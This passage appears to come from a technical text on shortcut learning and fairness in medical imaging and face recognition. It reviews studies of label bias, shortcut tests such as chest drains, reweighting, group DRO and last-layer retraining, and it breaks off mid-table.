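Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also studied the effect of group size in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained networks to sort mammograms into dense and less dense breast tissue. They divided the data either by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly, or into three random thirds, which it could not tell apart at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as less dense. They set the threshold so that 10% of the less dense images in a validation set were classified as dense.

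| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | True positive rate, no wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

The figures are for the group with the wrong labels. Nearly all the harm fell on that group when it was small and had its own type of scanner, but when it was a random third, the other two thirds were harmed just as much.

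The result for Hologic depended on the validation labels. Wrong labels on Hologic images lowered the scores of dense images throughout the dataset, but a threshold chosen with correct validation labels was lower too. When the validation labels were also wrong, many correctly flagged images counted as false alarms. This raised the threshold, and the network missed almost half of the dense Hologic images. A hospital that suspects biased labels should therefore have experts recheck a validation set before it chooses a threshold. The study grouped images by scanner and simulated the label errors, so the numbers may differ for demographic groups.

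### When removal can improve predictions

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* combines separability with the cause of a group difference to ask when removal can make predictions better. It sets two requirements. Removal is effective if it takes out group information that ERM would have encoded. It is harmless if Z keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label where the model is used. The two requirements conflict if the training data and later data have the same distribution:

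1. An ideal ERM model encodes only what helps to predict the label in the training data.
2. Removal can therefore be effective only if group information helps there, beyond what the features of the disease already reveal.
3. Removal is harmless only if group information does not help in the later data.
4. If the two distributions are the same, group information cannot help in one and be useless in the other.

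The argument applies to ideal models with unlimited data. A real network can rely too much on a weak clue, so a mild penalty might still improve it. The proof also concerns predictive information rather than gaps, so it does not rule out the smaller gaps that Yang and colleagues obtained on data from the original hospital. But it does mean that if a team expects complete removal to improve predictions, it must also expect the group difference to change or disappear.

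An experiment with 660 training runs tested this on the eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. It treated the original data as unbiased and added a bias to one group's training data by dropping cases, altering images or changing labels. When neither the training data nor the test data had an added bias, adversarial removal left accuracy the same or lowered it, for both groups and in every pair. When only the training data had an added bias, the outcome depended on its type and on separability:

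| Bias added to the training data | Groups easy to tell apart | Groups hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images (presentation) | Better for the disadvantaged group | Worse |
| Dropped cases (prevalence) | Little benefit | Worse |
| Changed labels (annotation) | Little benefit | Worse |

A likely reason for the losses in the last column is that features of the group and of the disease are more mixed when the group is hard to recognise, so removing the group features also damages the disease features. The gains came where one group's images had an artificial difference that was absent from the test data, making it spurious by construction. But if the disease really looks different in women, that difference will still be there when the hospital uses the model.

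Sex is easy to recognise in the hospital's X-rays, which meets one condition for successful removal, but removing it is a poor way to deal with chest drains. If equal numbers of women and men had drains, knowing that a patient had one would not help predict their sex. A representation could then contain no information about sex, and the classifier could still miss every patient without a drain.

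## Experiments that test whether a gap comes from a shortcut

The hospital can use a probe to learn that its classifier encodes sex, and an audit to learn that the classifier misses more sick women than sick men. Even together, these findings don't show that encoding sex causes the gap. To test that, someone has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else as steady as possible, and see whether the gap changes.

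### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues vary how strongly a network encodes the group. Their network has two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, and both draw on the same representation Z. A multiplier controls how the age output's errors feed back into the shared layers during training. A positive multiplier makes the network encode age more strongly, a negative one makes it discard age, and zero gives an ordinary disease classifier. The test has four steps:

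1. Train 125 networks, using 25 values of the multiplier and five random starts for each.
2. Use a linear probe to predict age from each network's Z. The smaller the probe's average error in years, the stronger the encoding.
3. Measure each network's AUROC for the disease, and how much its error rates change with age.
4. Drop networks with an AUROC below 0.8, and check whether unfairness rises with encoding among the rest.

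To measure unfairness, they fit a logistic curve to the classifier's decisions, once among sick patients and once among healthy ones:

log odds of a flag = α + β · age

They then average the sizes of the two slopes:

s = (|β_sick| + |β_healthy|) / 2

If s is 0.02, the odds of a flag change by a factor of about e^(0.02 · 10) = 1.22 for every ten years of age.

The main experiment tested classifiers for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in NIH-CXR14. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The probe on the ordinary effusion classifier had an error of 11.9 years, so that classifier encoded age only weakly. Brown and colleagues repeated the test after dropping patients from the training data to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. They also tested race in a classifier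 for enlarged hearts, and age in a classifier for skin conditions. A positive correlation below means that networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Task and attribute | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
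| Effusion and age, link removed | about zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | does not apply | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If a classifier's gap depends on the age information in Z, the gap should shrink as Z encodes less of it, and a plot of unfairness against encoding will slope. If the plot is flat, something else must produce the gap. The acne classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age made no clear difference to the gap. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes for results like this, such as a condition that looks different in some patients, or poorer labels.

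A slope alone does not establish a shortcut, because a model that uses age correctly can also have error rates that vary with age. The test therefore also records performance. For enlarged hearts, some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and just as accurate, so the original gap was avoidable. For effusion in the original data, networks that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate, which is harder to interpret.

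The test also gives good evidence that encoding alone is a poor indicator of harm. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probes off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, s averaged 0.0016 with the link removed and 0.0384 with the stronger link. These are changes of about 1.6% and 47% per decade of age.

The test's conclusions are less convincing in borderline cases. Brown and colleagues conclude that the original effusion classifier used a shortcut and that the acne classifier did not, but the correlations, 0.22 and 0.18, are almost the same. They caution that the test detects shortcuts but does not measure their size. A plot can also look flat because the multiplier barely changed the encoding, or because some groups are too small to measure fairness well. And a flat plot for sex would not rule out that the hospital's classifier relies on chest drains, since the multiplier would change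 what the network encodes about sex but might not affect that reliance.

Researchers can also change the encoding without retraining the network. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used linear erasure to remove age, sex and race from the representations of CheXpert images, then trained new classifiers on what was left. Before erasure, classifiers using representations from BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and captions, wrongly cleared patients under 40 more often than the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With a network specialised in X-rays, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

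This result does not establish that age was a shortcut. The first model wrongly cleared patients of 80 and over slightly less often than the largest group, but the second wrongly cleared them 3.5 points more often. Any model that stops using age will tend to score the young higher and the old lower, whether or not it was right to use age before. The experiment also removed three attributes at once, so the change may not be due to age alone.

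The result of such a test may not hold for other patients. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, used the same measure of unfairness for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR. Adversarial removal of age reduced the change per decade from 32% to 22% when training and test patients had similar ages. When their ages differed greatly, the figure was 32% with or without removal. A hospital should therefore run the test on patients whose ages resemble those of its own patients.

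### Cropping images and swapping datasets

Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue causes the sex gap by changing the images and the datasets. They used one image per patient, showing the disease where possible, because some patients in the public collections have dozens of images (one in NIH-CXR14 has 184) and would otherwise dominate the data. They trained networks on sets with no women, half women or only women, over ten random splits of the data, and tested every network on equal numbers of women and men.

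If the mix of sexes in the training set were the only cause of the gaps, the model would perform better on whichever sex made up the training set. That did not happen for most combinations of disease and dataset. Cropping out the breasts lowered performance slightly for both sexes without closing the gap. This is reasonable evidence against breast shadows as the main cause, but weaker evidence against anatomy in general, because the upper chest also differs between the sexes and the crop removes part of the lungs.

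For pneumothorax, they then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on test images from NIH-CXR14, regardless of which collection was used for training. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in those test images or their labels. A shortcut is still possible, because networks could learn the same one from both collections, and it could improve their predictions only on the NIH-CXR14 images.

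Weng and colleagues reason that if biological differences were the main cause, the gap for a given disease should be similar in every dataset. The gap varies between datasets, so they conclude that biology may not be the main cause. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that biology has the same effect in every dataset and that no other factor masks it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that anatomy lowers AUROC for women by 2 points in every hospital. Poor labels lower it by another 3 points for women in one archive, and by 4 points for men in a second. The measured gap is then 5 points in men's favour in the first archive and 2 points in women's favour in the second, even though the effect of anatomy is the same in both. From these two gaps alone, we can be certain only that factors specific to the archives account for the 7-point difference between them, and so for at least 3.5 points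 in one of the two archives; we can't determine the size of the shared effect.

The effect of anatomy could also vary between hospitals, because breast tissue may matter more with some machines or exposure settings than with others. A factor can be specific to a dataset without being spurious. If one hospital sees women at an earlier stage of disease, its images will show a real difference that another hospital's images lack. So the argument is evidence against a biological gap that is large and the same everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gap or one that depends on local practice.

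The gap on NIH-CXR14 may depend on how researchers sample the data and measure performance. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports that its two models' average AUROC across diseases differed by only 0.001 to 0.003 between men and women on the collection's official test set. Such an average can hide gaps in opposite directions, and Weng and colleagues found that models did better on men for some diseases and on women for others. Lotfinia and colleagues tested each finding separately and also found no significant sex difference on NIH-CXR14. But within hospitals, a difference typically had to reach about 0.035 to count as significant, so their tests could easily miss a gap of 0.01 or 0.02. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia model that did modestly better on men even though its test set was balanced by sex and label.

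Comparing groups within a single hospital is another way to isolate a cause. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from several hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of 117 models. No model showed a significant difference within either of the two hospitals that record race. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical difference was 0.060, about the same as the 0.059 in the pooled data. It lost significance because there were fewer patients, so this result doesn't show that the pooled gap came from differences between hospitals. In CheXpert, the typical difference was 0.034, about what chance would produce.

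The result is clearer for false positives. The typical difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 21 percentage points in the pooled data, compared with 12 in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Mixing data from different hospitals probably inflated the pooled figure.

### Slice discovery

Each of these experiments needs a suspected shortcut to test. When researchers don't have one, slice discovery methods can help them find one. These methods group similar cases into "slices" and pick out the ones a model handles worst, so that people can look for what the cases in them share.

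Olesen and colleagues started from their classifier's own representation of each X-ray. They compressed it to 128 numbers with an extra layer that they trained on the same diagnosis, then clustered images with and without the disease separately. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared distance between the classifier's score and the label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Yᵢ)²

The classifier predicts poorly on clusters with a high Brier score. For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters contained different shares of images with chest drains, which suggested that the classifier was using the drain as a shortcut.

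Drains could explain why Weng and colleagues found opposite gaps in the two collections. In NIH-CXR14, the extra drains are among men with a pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on drains should detect the condition in more of them. In CheXpert, the extra drains are among men without a pneumothorax, so the classifier should give those men misleadingly high scores and do worse on men. Both predictions match the measured gaps.

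Olesen and colleagues tested whether a shortcut explained the performance gap between sexes on CheXpert. When they balanced chest drains in the test set, the p-value for the sex difference in AUROC rose from below 0.001 to above 0.1, though a smaller gap may remain.

For NIH-CXR14, they had no drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, but a rough calculation is possible. The model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. If both sexes are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of these two figures:

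men: 0.495 × 0.94 + 0.505 × 0.77 = 0.854

women: 0.428 × 0.94 + 0.572 × 0.77 = 0.843

On these figures, drains would explain a gap of about one point. A much larger gap would need another cause as well, or a model that relied more heavily on drains.

Matching men and women on drains also partly matches them on disease severity, because doctors are more likely to drain a large air pocket than a small one. If the gap then closes, it could have come from the shortcut, from a real difference in severity, or from both. The clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. Olesen and colleagues think drains explain most of the gap, partly because drains raised the classifier's scores even in patients without a pneumothorax, which severity cannot explain.

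The same method turned up a new suspect for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Olesen and colleagues looked for the cables of heart monitors in 100 images from each of four clusters:

| Patients | Images with cables in the best cluster | Images with cables in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The classifier did well when cables and disease occurred together and badly when they did not, as expected if it used cables as a sign of disease. But Olesen and colleagues are not radiologists, and they did not test whether the gap closed when cables were equally common in both sexes. Cables may also be more common in patients who are sicker in other ways. They are a plausible explanation of the sex gap in atelectasis, but this explanation still needs to be tested.

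Slice discovery works only if someone can recognise what the images in a cluster share. A drain is easy to see, but a faint difference in how a scanner processes images may not be. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a method that looks for shortcuts directly in the pixels, using an already trained model. Its evidence is also correlational, so it can help locate a possible shortcut but cannot replace an experiment.

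### Hair and makeup in face recognition

Face recognition offers a similar case outside medicine. A face matcher computes a similarity score for two photographs. A false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person, and a false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people. Both errors are often more common for women than for men.

Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested whether hair and makeup caused the accuracy gap between women and men. They used three face matchers, one of them trained on equal numbers of women and men. Most of their photographs were mugshots from the MORPH collection, taken under controlled conditions, and the rest were pictures of Asian celebrities from the web. In the mugshots, women's faces more often filled 25% to 45% of the image, and men's more often filled 45%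 to 70%, because women's hair covered more of the face and their faces were smaller on average.

To equalise how much of the face was visible, Albiero and colleagues blanked out the parts of every photograph where women's faces rarely showed. They then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face area matched it best. This left, for example, 12,383 photographs each of African-American women and men. In the mugshots, the women's false non-match rate was then as low as the men's or slightly lower. Balancing makeup as well lowered it further for white women. Among the celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close.

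The gap in false matches remained. When Albiero and colleagues grouped faces by similarity, women's faces merged into clusters sooner than men's, so the matchers represented different women as more alike than different men. The researchers suggested that differences in face size and shape might be the reason.

A year later, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, found another explanation. About 70% of the white men's mugshots and 90% of the African-American men's appeared to show facial hair. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so beards help a matcher to tell men apart. Bhatta and colleagues removed bald and bearded people and matched the remaining women and men on where hair appeared in the image. They measured the gap as the distance between women's and men's average similarity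 scores, in standard deviations. These are the results for pairs of different people in MORPH:

| Matcher and group | All photographs | Random subsets of the same size | Hair balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, African-American | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.129 |
| ArcFace, white | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| Gender-balanced training, African-American | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.085 |
| Gender-balanced training, white | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.113 |

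The random subsets serve as a control, showing that having fewer photographs did not by itself shrink the gap. When ArcFace, a widely used matcher, was tested on white people, most of the gap remained. For pairs of photographs of the same person, balancing hair removed nearly all of the gap, but this result is less certain because few such pairs were left and the random subsets varied widely.

These studies show that it is risky to attribute the gap that remains after controls to biology. After Albiero and colleagues controlled for visible skin and makeup, the remaining gap looked like a difference in face shape until a later study controlled for beards. Lighting and hairstyle may also contribute to gaps between racial groups. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that controlling the brightness of photographs reduced the gap between two groups of women by roughly 30% to 58%. *Exploring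 Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) names hairstyle, skin tone and face shape as possible confounders in comparisons of African-American and white faces.

Balancing the test photographs does not improve the matcher, however, or settle whether the original difference was spurious. Women and men at an airport gate will still differ in hairstyle and facial hair. Beards are a good example of a shortcut feature, because they help to tell men apart but can be shaved off at any time. Hair over the face hides information that any matcher would need. The two causes also call for different responses. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) describes a threshold that varies with the amount of facial hair. With a fixed threshold, the false match rate for white men was nearly 25 times as high for some combinations of facial hair as for others. The variable threshold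 brought this ratio below 2. A threshold cannot restore the parts of a face that hair covers, but a rule about how to take the photograph might keep them visible.

### Toolkits, and tests that disagree

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) is a program that combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, including probes, clustering and fairness metrics. Most of these methods need only a model's representations, the labels and the group attribute.

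Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 shortcut-detection methods on artificial data with no shortcut in it. Three of them reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. When the data contained a strong shortcut, eight methods detected it. The other four never reported anything, since most of them depend on how a model behaves in training.

In CheXpert, a dataset of real X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods flagged a sex shortcut, depending on the network. Without the three methods that always flag a shortcut, the count is three to five of ten. The probes flagged sex but not race, although probes in other studies have recovered race from X-ray representations, so the result depends on the threshold chosen. In celebrity photographs, where gender correlates strongly with features such as heavy makeup, seven of the ten methods flagged a gender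 shortcut.

Even full agreement would leave the main question open. The program looks for any link between representation and group that remains among cases with the same label:

I(Z; A ∣ Y) > 0

Here I is the mutual information, which is zero only if Z and A are independent once Y is known. A presentation shift also makes I positive, so breast density would do so even in a model that handled it correctly. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that their methods detect only encoding.

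It is therefore a mistake to treat the tests as votes. Several of them may repeat the same measurement in different forms, and others answer different questions, so results that seem to conflict can all be correct. Some combinations are informative in themselves:

| Results | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the group, but the gap does not change with encoding | The model encodes the group, but this does not cause the gap | Labels, how the disease looks in each group, other shortcuts |
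| The gap shrinks with weaker encoding, and performance holds up | The model uses the group as a shortcut | Whether the improvement holds where the model will be used |
| The gap shrinks with weaker encoding, but performance falls | The group helps to predict the label in these data | Whether that link will last |
| The gap does not change with the encoding of sex, but closes when drains are balanced | The model relies on drains, or the sexes differ in severity | Scores before and after treatment |
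| The gap reverses in another dataset | Something other than a constant biological effect matters | Labels, equipment, stage of disease |

If two tests of the same question still disagree, the first thing to compare is the smallest difference each could have detected, because a small test set can make a real gap seem to have closed. After that, a test that changes only the suspected feature deserves more weight than one that also changes the mix of patients.

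The hospital could run such a test. Many patients with a pneumothorax have one X-ray before doctors insert the drain and another soon after. Sex and anatomy are the same in both, and the air pocket has usually shrunk by the second. If the classifier's score goes up anyway, the classifier is probably responding to the drain.

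## Reweighting and balancing the training data

If the paired X-rays show that the classifier responds to the drain, the hospital can retrain it on the same images, giving some more weight in the average loss and giving others less weight or dropping them. This is far cheaper than gathering new images, so researchers often try it early, but whether it helps depends on what caused the gap.

### Three ways to balance a dataset

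Suppose the hospital has 1,000 training X-rays (the numbers are invented):

| | Sick | Healthy | Total | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 | 360 | 600 | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

Balancing groups gives men and women the same total weight. Each woman's image counts 1.25 times and each man's counts 0.83 times, but the share who are sick stays at 40% among men and 10% among women.

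Balancing labels gives sick and healthy patients the same total weight. The share of sick patients rises to 63% among men and 22% among women. Because most sick patients are men, men's share of the total weight also rises, from 60% to 68%. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing one variable can make the other less balanced, and they work out when this happens.

Neither method weakens the link between sex and disease. A man's odds of being sick are six times a woman's both in the original data and after either kind of balancing.

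Joint balancing removes the link. It gives each case the weight

w(a, y) = P(Y = y) · P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

The numerator is the share of the data each table cell would have if sex and disease were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. For sick women, the weight is 0.28 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 2.8.

| Cell | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 240 | 0.7 | 168 |
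| Healthy men | 360 | 1.2 | 432 |
| Sick women | 40 | 2.8 | 112 |
| Healthy women | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |

Now 28% of each sex is sick, the same as in the whole dataset. The hospital could also resample the images in these proportions, or discard images until all four cells are the same size. Discarding would leave only 160 of the original 1,000 images, 40 in each cell.

The weights add no information. The classifier still has only 40 images of sick women to learn from, and any mislabeled images among them also get a weight of 2.8.

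*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies the same weights, under the name "reweighing", to the records of people in treatment for opioid addiction. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that similarly simple methods, which balance labels and groups, matched more complex ones on the usual benchmarks. But *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that it is still hard to say when reweighting works on real data, because such data contain social biases. In one earlier result it reviews, reweighting reduced bias in a decision tree but did not make a nearest-neighbour classifier fairer.

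### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Joint balancing fixes the weights before training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes them during training, according to which group the model currently handles worst. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for large networks. A group g here is usually a combination of a label and a suspected shortcut, such as "pneumothorax, no drain". Training goes as follows:

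1. Give every group the same weight q_g, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a case from one of the groups and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this case, with a step size proportional to q_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With four groups, each weight starts at 0.25. If η is 0.1 and the first case has a loss of 2, its group's weight rises to 0.289 and the other three each fall to 0.237. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in training until the network improves on them.

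A large network can cancel the effect of reweighting and balancing by memorising the training data. Once it classifies every training case correctly, every group's loss is close to zero, and weighting the groups differently makes hardly any difference. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did no better than ERM on celebrity photographs under standard settings, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both. Group DRO did better when they stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large network weights, which kept the network from fitting every training case.

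They then compared tuned versions of ERM, fixed weights that gave every group equal influence, and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the task is again to recognise blond hair. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to answering "yes".

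| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights produced most of the gain on the two image datasets but made results worse on the text data, where the network seems to have fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO can only work against a shortcut if the chosen groups capture it. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) shows that the method can fail when the groups do not. For example, a hospital that defined its groups by sex and disease would have no group for sick patients without drains, and might never notice that the classifier fails on them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the method also needs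 a group label for every training and validation case.

Group DRO also assumes that the network can reduce a high loss. That is reasonable when the loss comes from a shortcut. But if one group's images are simply less informative, or its labels are wrong, its loss will stay high and its weight will keep growing. Improving any other group does not improve the objective, so group DRO can lead to levelling down when the gap is genuine.

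### Last-layer retraining

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds images in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. Even a network trained only on birds with the expected background went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

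In the notation of the invented classifier, h was sound and g was at fault. Last-layer retraining therefore replaces only g:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without any balancing.
2. Discard g and freeze h.
3. Take a small set of cases that the network has not trained on, and discard cases at random until every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
4. Compute Z for these cases and fit a new g by logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most of the numbers in Z.
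5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random subsets, and average the resulting weights. Kirichenko and colleagues used ten.

This took minutes on a single graphics processor. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting abuse in online comments. These results are about as good as group DRO's, although group DRO did better on MultiNLI (77.7% against 74.7%). Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, as expected, because the shortcut helps on data like the training data.

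The method fails if h never learned the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case in images that paired a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit perfectly predicted the answer in training, the network learned much less about the vehicle. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can also discard useful features before its last layer. They retrained the classifier on features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

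### Four causal graphs

To find out when joint balancing works, Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks in which they knew the cause of every correlation. The "group" in these tasks is an artificial mark. X_Y, X_A and X_YA again stand for the parts of the input that depend on the label, the group and both.

The first task is the digit experiment with coloured noise, in which only the unobserved factor U links colour and label:

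X_Y ← Y ← U → A → X_A

The second uses Amazon reviews, and the model predicts from the text whether readers rated a review as helpful. This is a causal task, because readers respond to the text. The mark is a meaningless ending on common words, so that "the" becomes "thexxxx" or "theyyyy":

X_Y → Y ← U → A → X_A

The third task adds a green cross to the digit images, in a position that also correlates with the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the colour but not the cross. The fourth is the entangled version of the digit task, with the rule "colour = Y OR A":

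Y → X_YA ← A

They tested each model on data like its own training data and on data in which the artificial links were absent.

| Task and training data | Accuracy, data like the training data | Accuracy, links absent | Worst group, links absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
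| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Digits with a second cue, jointly balanced | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Digits with an entangled colour | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Joint balancing almost completely solved the first problem. A probe could no longer detect the colour in the representation, and the equalized odds gap fell from 0.54 to 0.02.

On the reviews, joint balancing made the model invariant, meaning that it did about equally well with and without the link. Schrouff and colleagues describe the fall from 0.66 to 0.57 as a large loss in performance. Part of that fall just reflects losing the shortcut, because where the link was absent, the jointly balanced model was slightly better. But an accuracy of 0.58 is not far above guessing, and a penalty on the original data did better, as described below.

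With the second cue, the network could use the cross instead of the colour. Similarly, if the hospital balanced sex and disease, the classifier could still rely on drains, and if the hospital then balanced drains, the classifier could switch to heart monitor cables.

Balancing label and group does not stop a model from relying on the entangled colour in both groups. If the four combinations of Y and A are equally common, three of them have colour 1 and two of those three have Y = 1, so the best score for that colour is 2/3. At a threshold of one half, a model that uses only the colour is right 75% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every example in the remaining colour-1 combination.

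Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing gives an invariant and optimal model if two conditions hold in the balanced data. First, among cases with the same label, the task features X_Y must not depend on the group. Second, once X_Y is known, the rest of the input must provide no further information about the label. Tasks like the first one generally meet both conditions. A presentation shift violates the first condition because the appearance of the disease depends on the group.

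### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

In the first task, joint balancing produces the data that would have existed if U had never linked label and group. It does not do so in the reviews, because balancing them creates a new correlation.

Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them well written, and that quality is unrelated to the word ending. One ending appears on reviews of a popular kind of product, which readers like to mark as helpful. These figures are invented:

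| Ending | Quality | Reviews | Helpful | Not helpful | Weighted total after joint balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xxxx | Good | 250 | 225 | 25 | 202 |
| xxxx | Poor | 250 | 125 | 125 | 298 |
| yyyy | Good | 250 | 125 | 125 | 298 |
| yyyy | Poor | 250 | 25 | 225 | 202 |

Of the reviews with "xxxx", 350 are helpful and 150 are not; of those with "yyyy", 150 are helpful and 350 are not. Joint balancing gives the common combinations a weight of 0.71 and the rare ones 1.67, which makes ending and helpfulness independent. But it also changes the share of well-written reviews from half of each group to 40% of the "xxxx" reviews and 60% of the "yyyy" reviews. The ending also remains useful for prediction, since 79% of the well-written "xxxx" reviews in the balanced data are helpful, compared with 70% of the well-written "yyyy" reviews.

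This happens because quality and product type both influence the rating. Among unhelpful reviews of a popular product, an unusually large share are badly written, and balancing gives those reviews more weight. Deleting the arrow from U to the rating would have left quality and ending unrelated.

The difference matters when a team combines balancing with regularisation, here a penalty that makes the model's scores independent of the group. For a causal task like the reviews, the appropriate penalty makes the scores independent of A overall. Quality and ending are unrelated in the original data, so this penalty removes no information the model needs. Balancing makes them related, so the same penalty then removes some information about quality. Schrouff and colleagues found that the penalty made a model trained on the original reviews invariant. On the balanced reviews, a medium penalty made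 the model less invariant, and accuracy was lower overall.

For the digit tasks, the appropriate penalty makes the scores independent of A among cases with the same label. The penalty made little difference when the cue was purely spurious, since balancing had already solved the problem. It markedly improved worst-group accuracy with the entangled colour but did harm with the second cue, probably because the network relied on the cross instead.

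| Task | Joint balancing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Purely spurious cue | Works | Works |
| Causal text task | Invariant but not optimal | Works on unbalanced data |
| Second cue | Falls short | Falls short, and can be worse than balancing alone |
| Entangled feature | Fails | Works |

In practice, developers do not have a causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to diagnose a failure from the results alone, using the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.84. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised both figures but barely changed the equalized odds gap, which suggests that poor features were not the main problem. A penalty on the unbalanced data cut the equalized odds gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15. Schrouff and colleagues took this as a sign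 of another cue that they had not balanced. The penalty's result is also a clear case of levelling down, since equal error rates mean that the model was about equally bad at one hair colour for both sexes.

### Which shifts these methods help with

The largest comparison of such methods dates from 2023. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and trained more than 10,000 models. They sorted the datasets by the main way in which training and test data differed. They also balanced the two parts of the network separately and measured the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points:

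| Main difference between training and test data | Balancing while learning h | Balancing while learning g |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute predicts the label only in training | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| An attribute is rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| A label is rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
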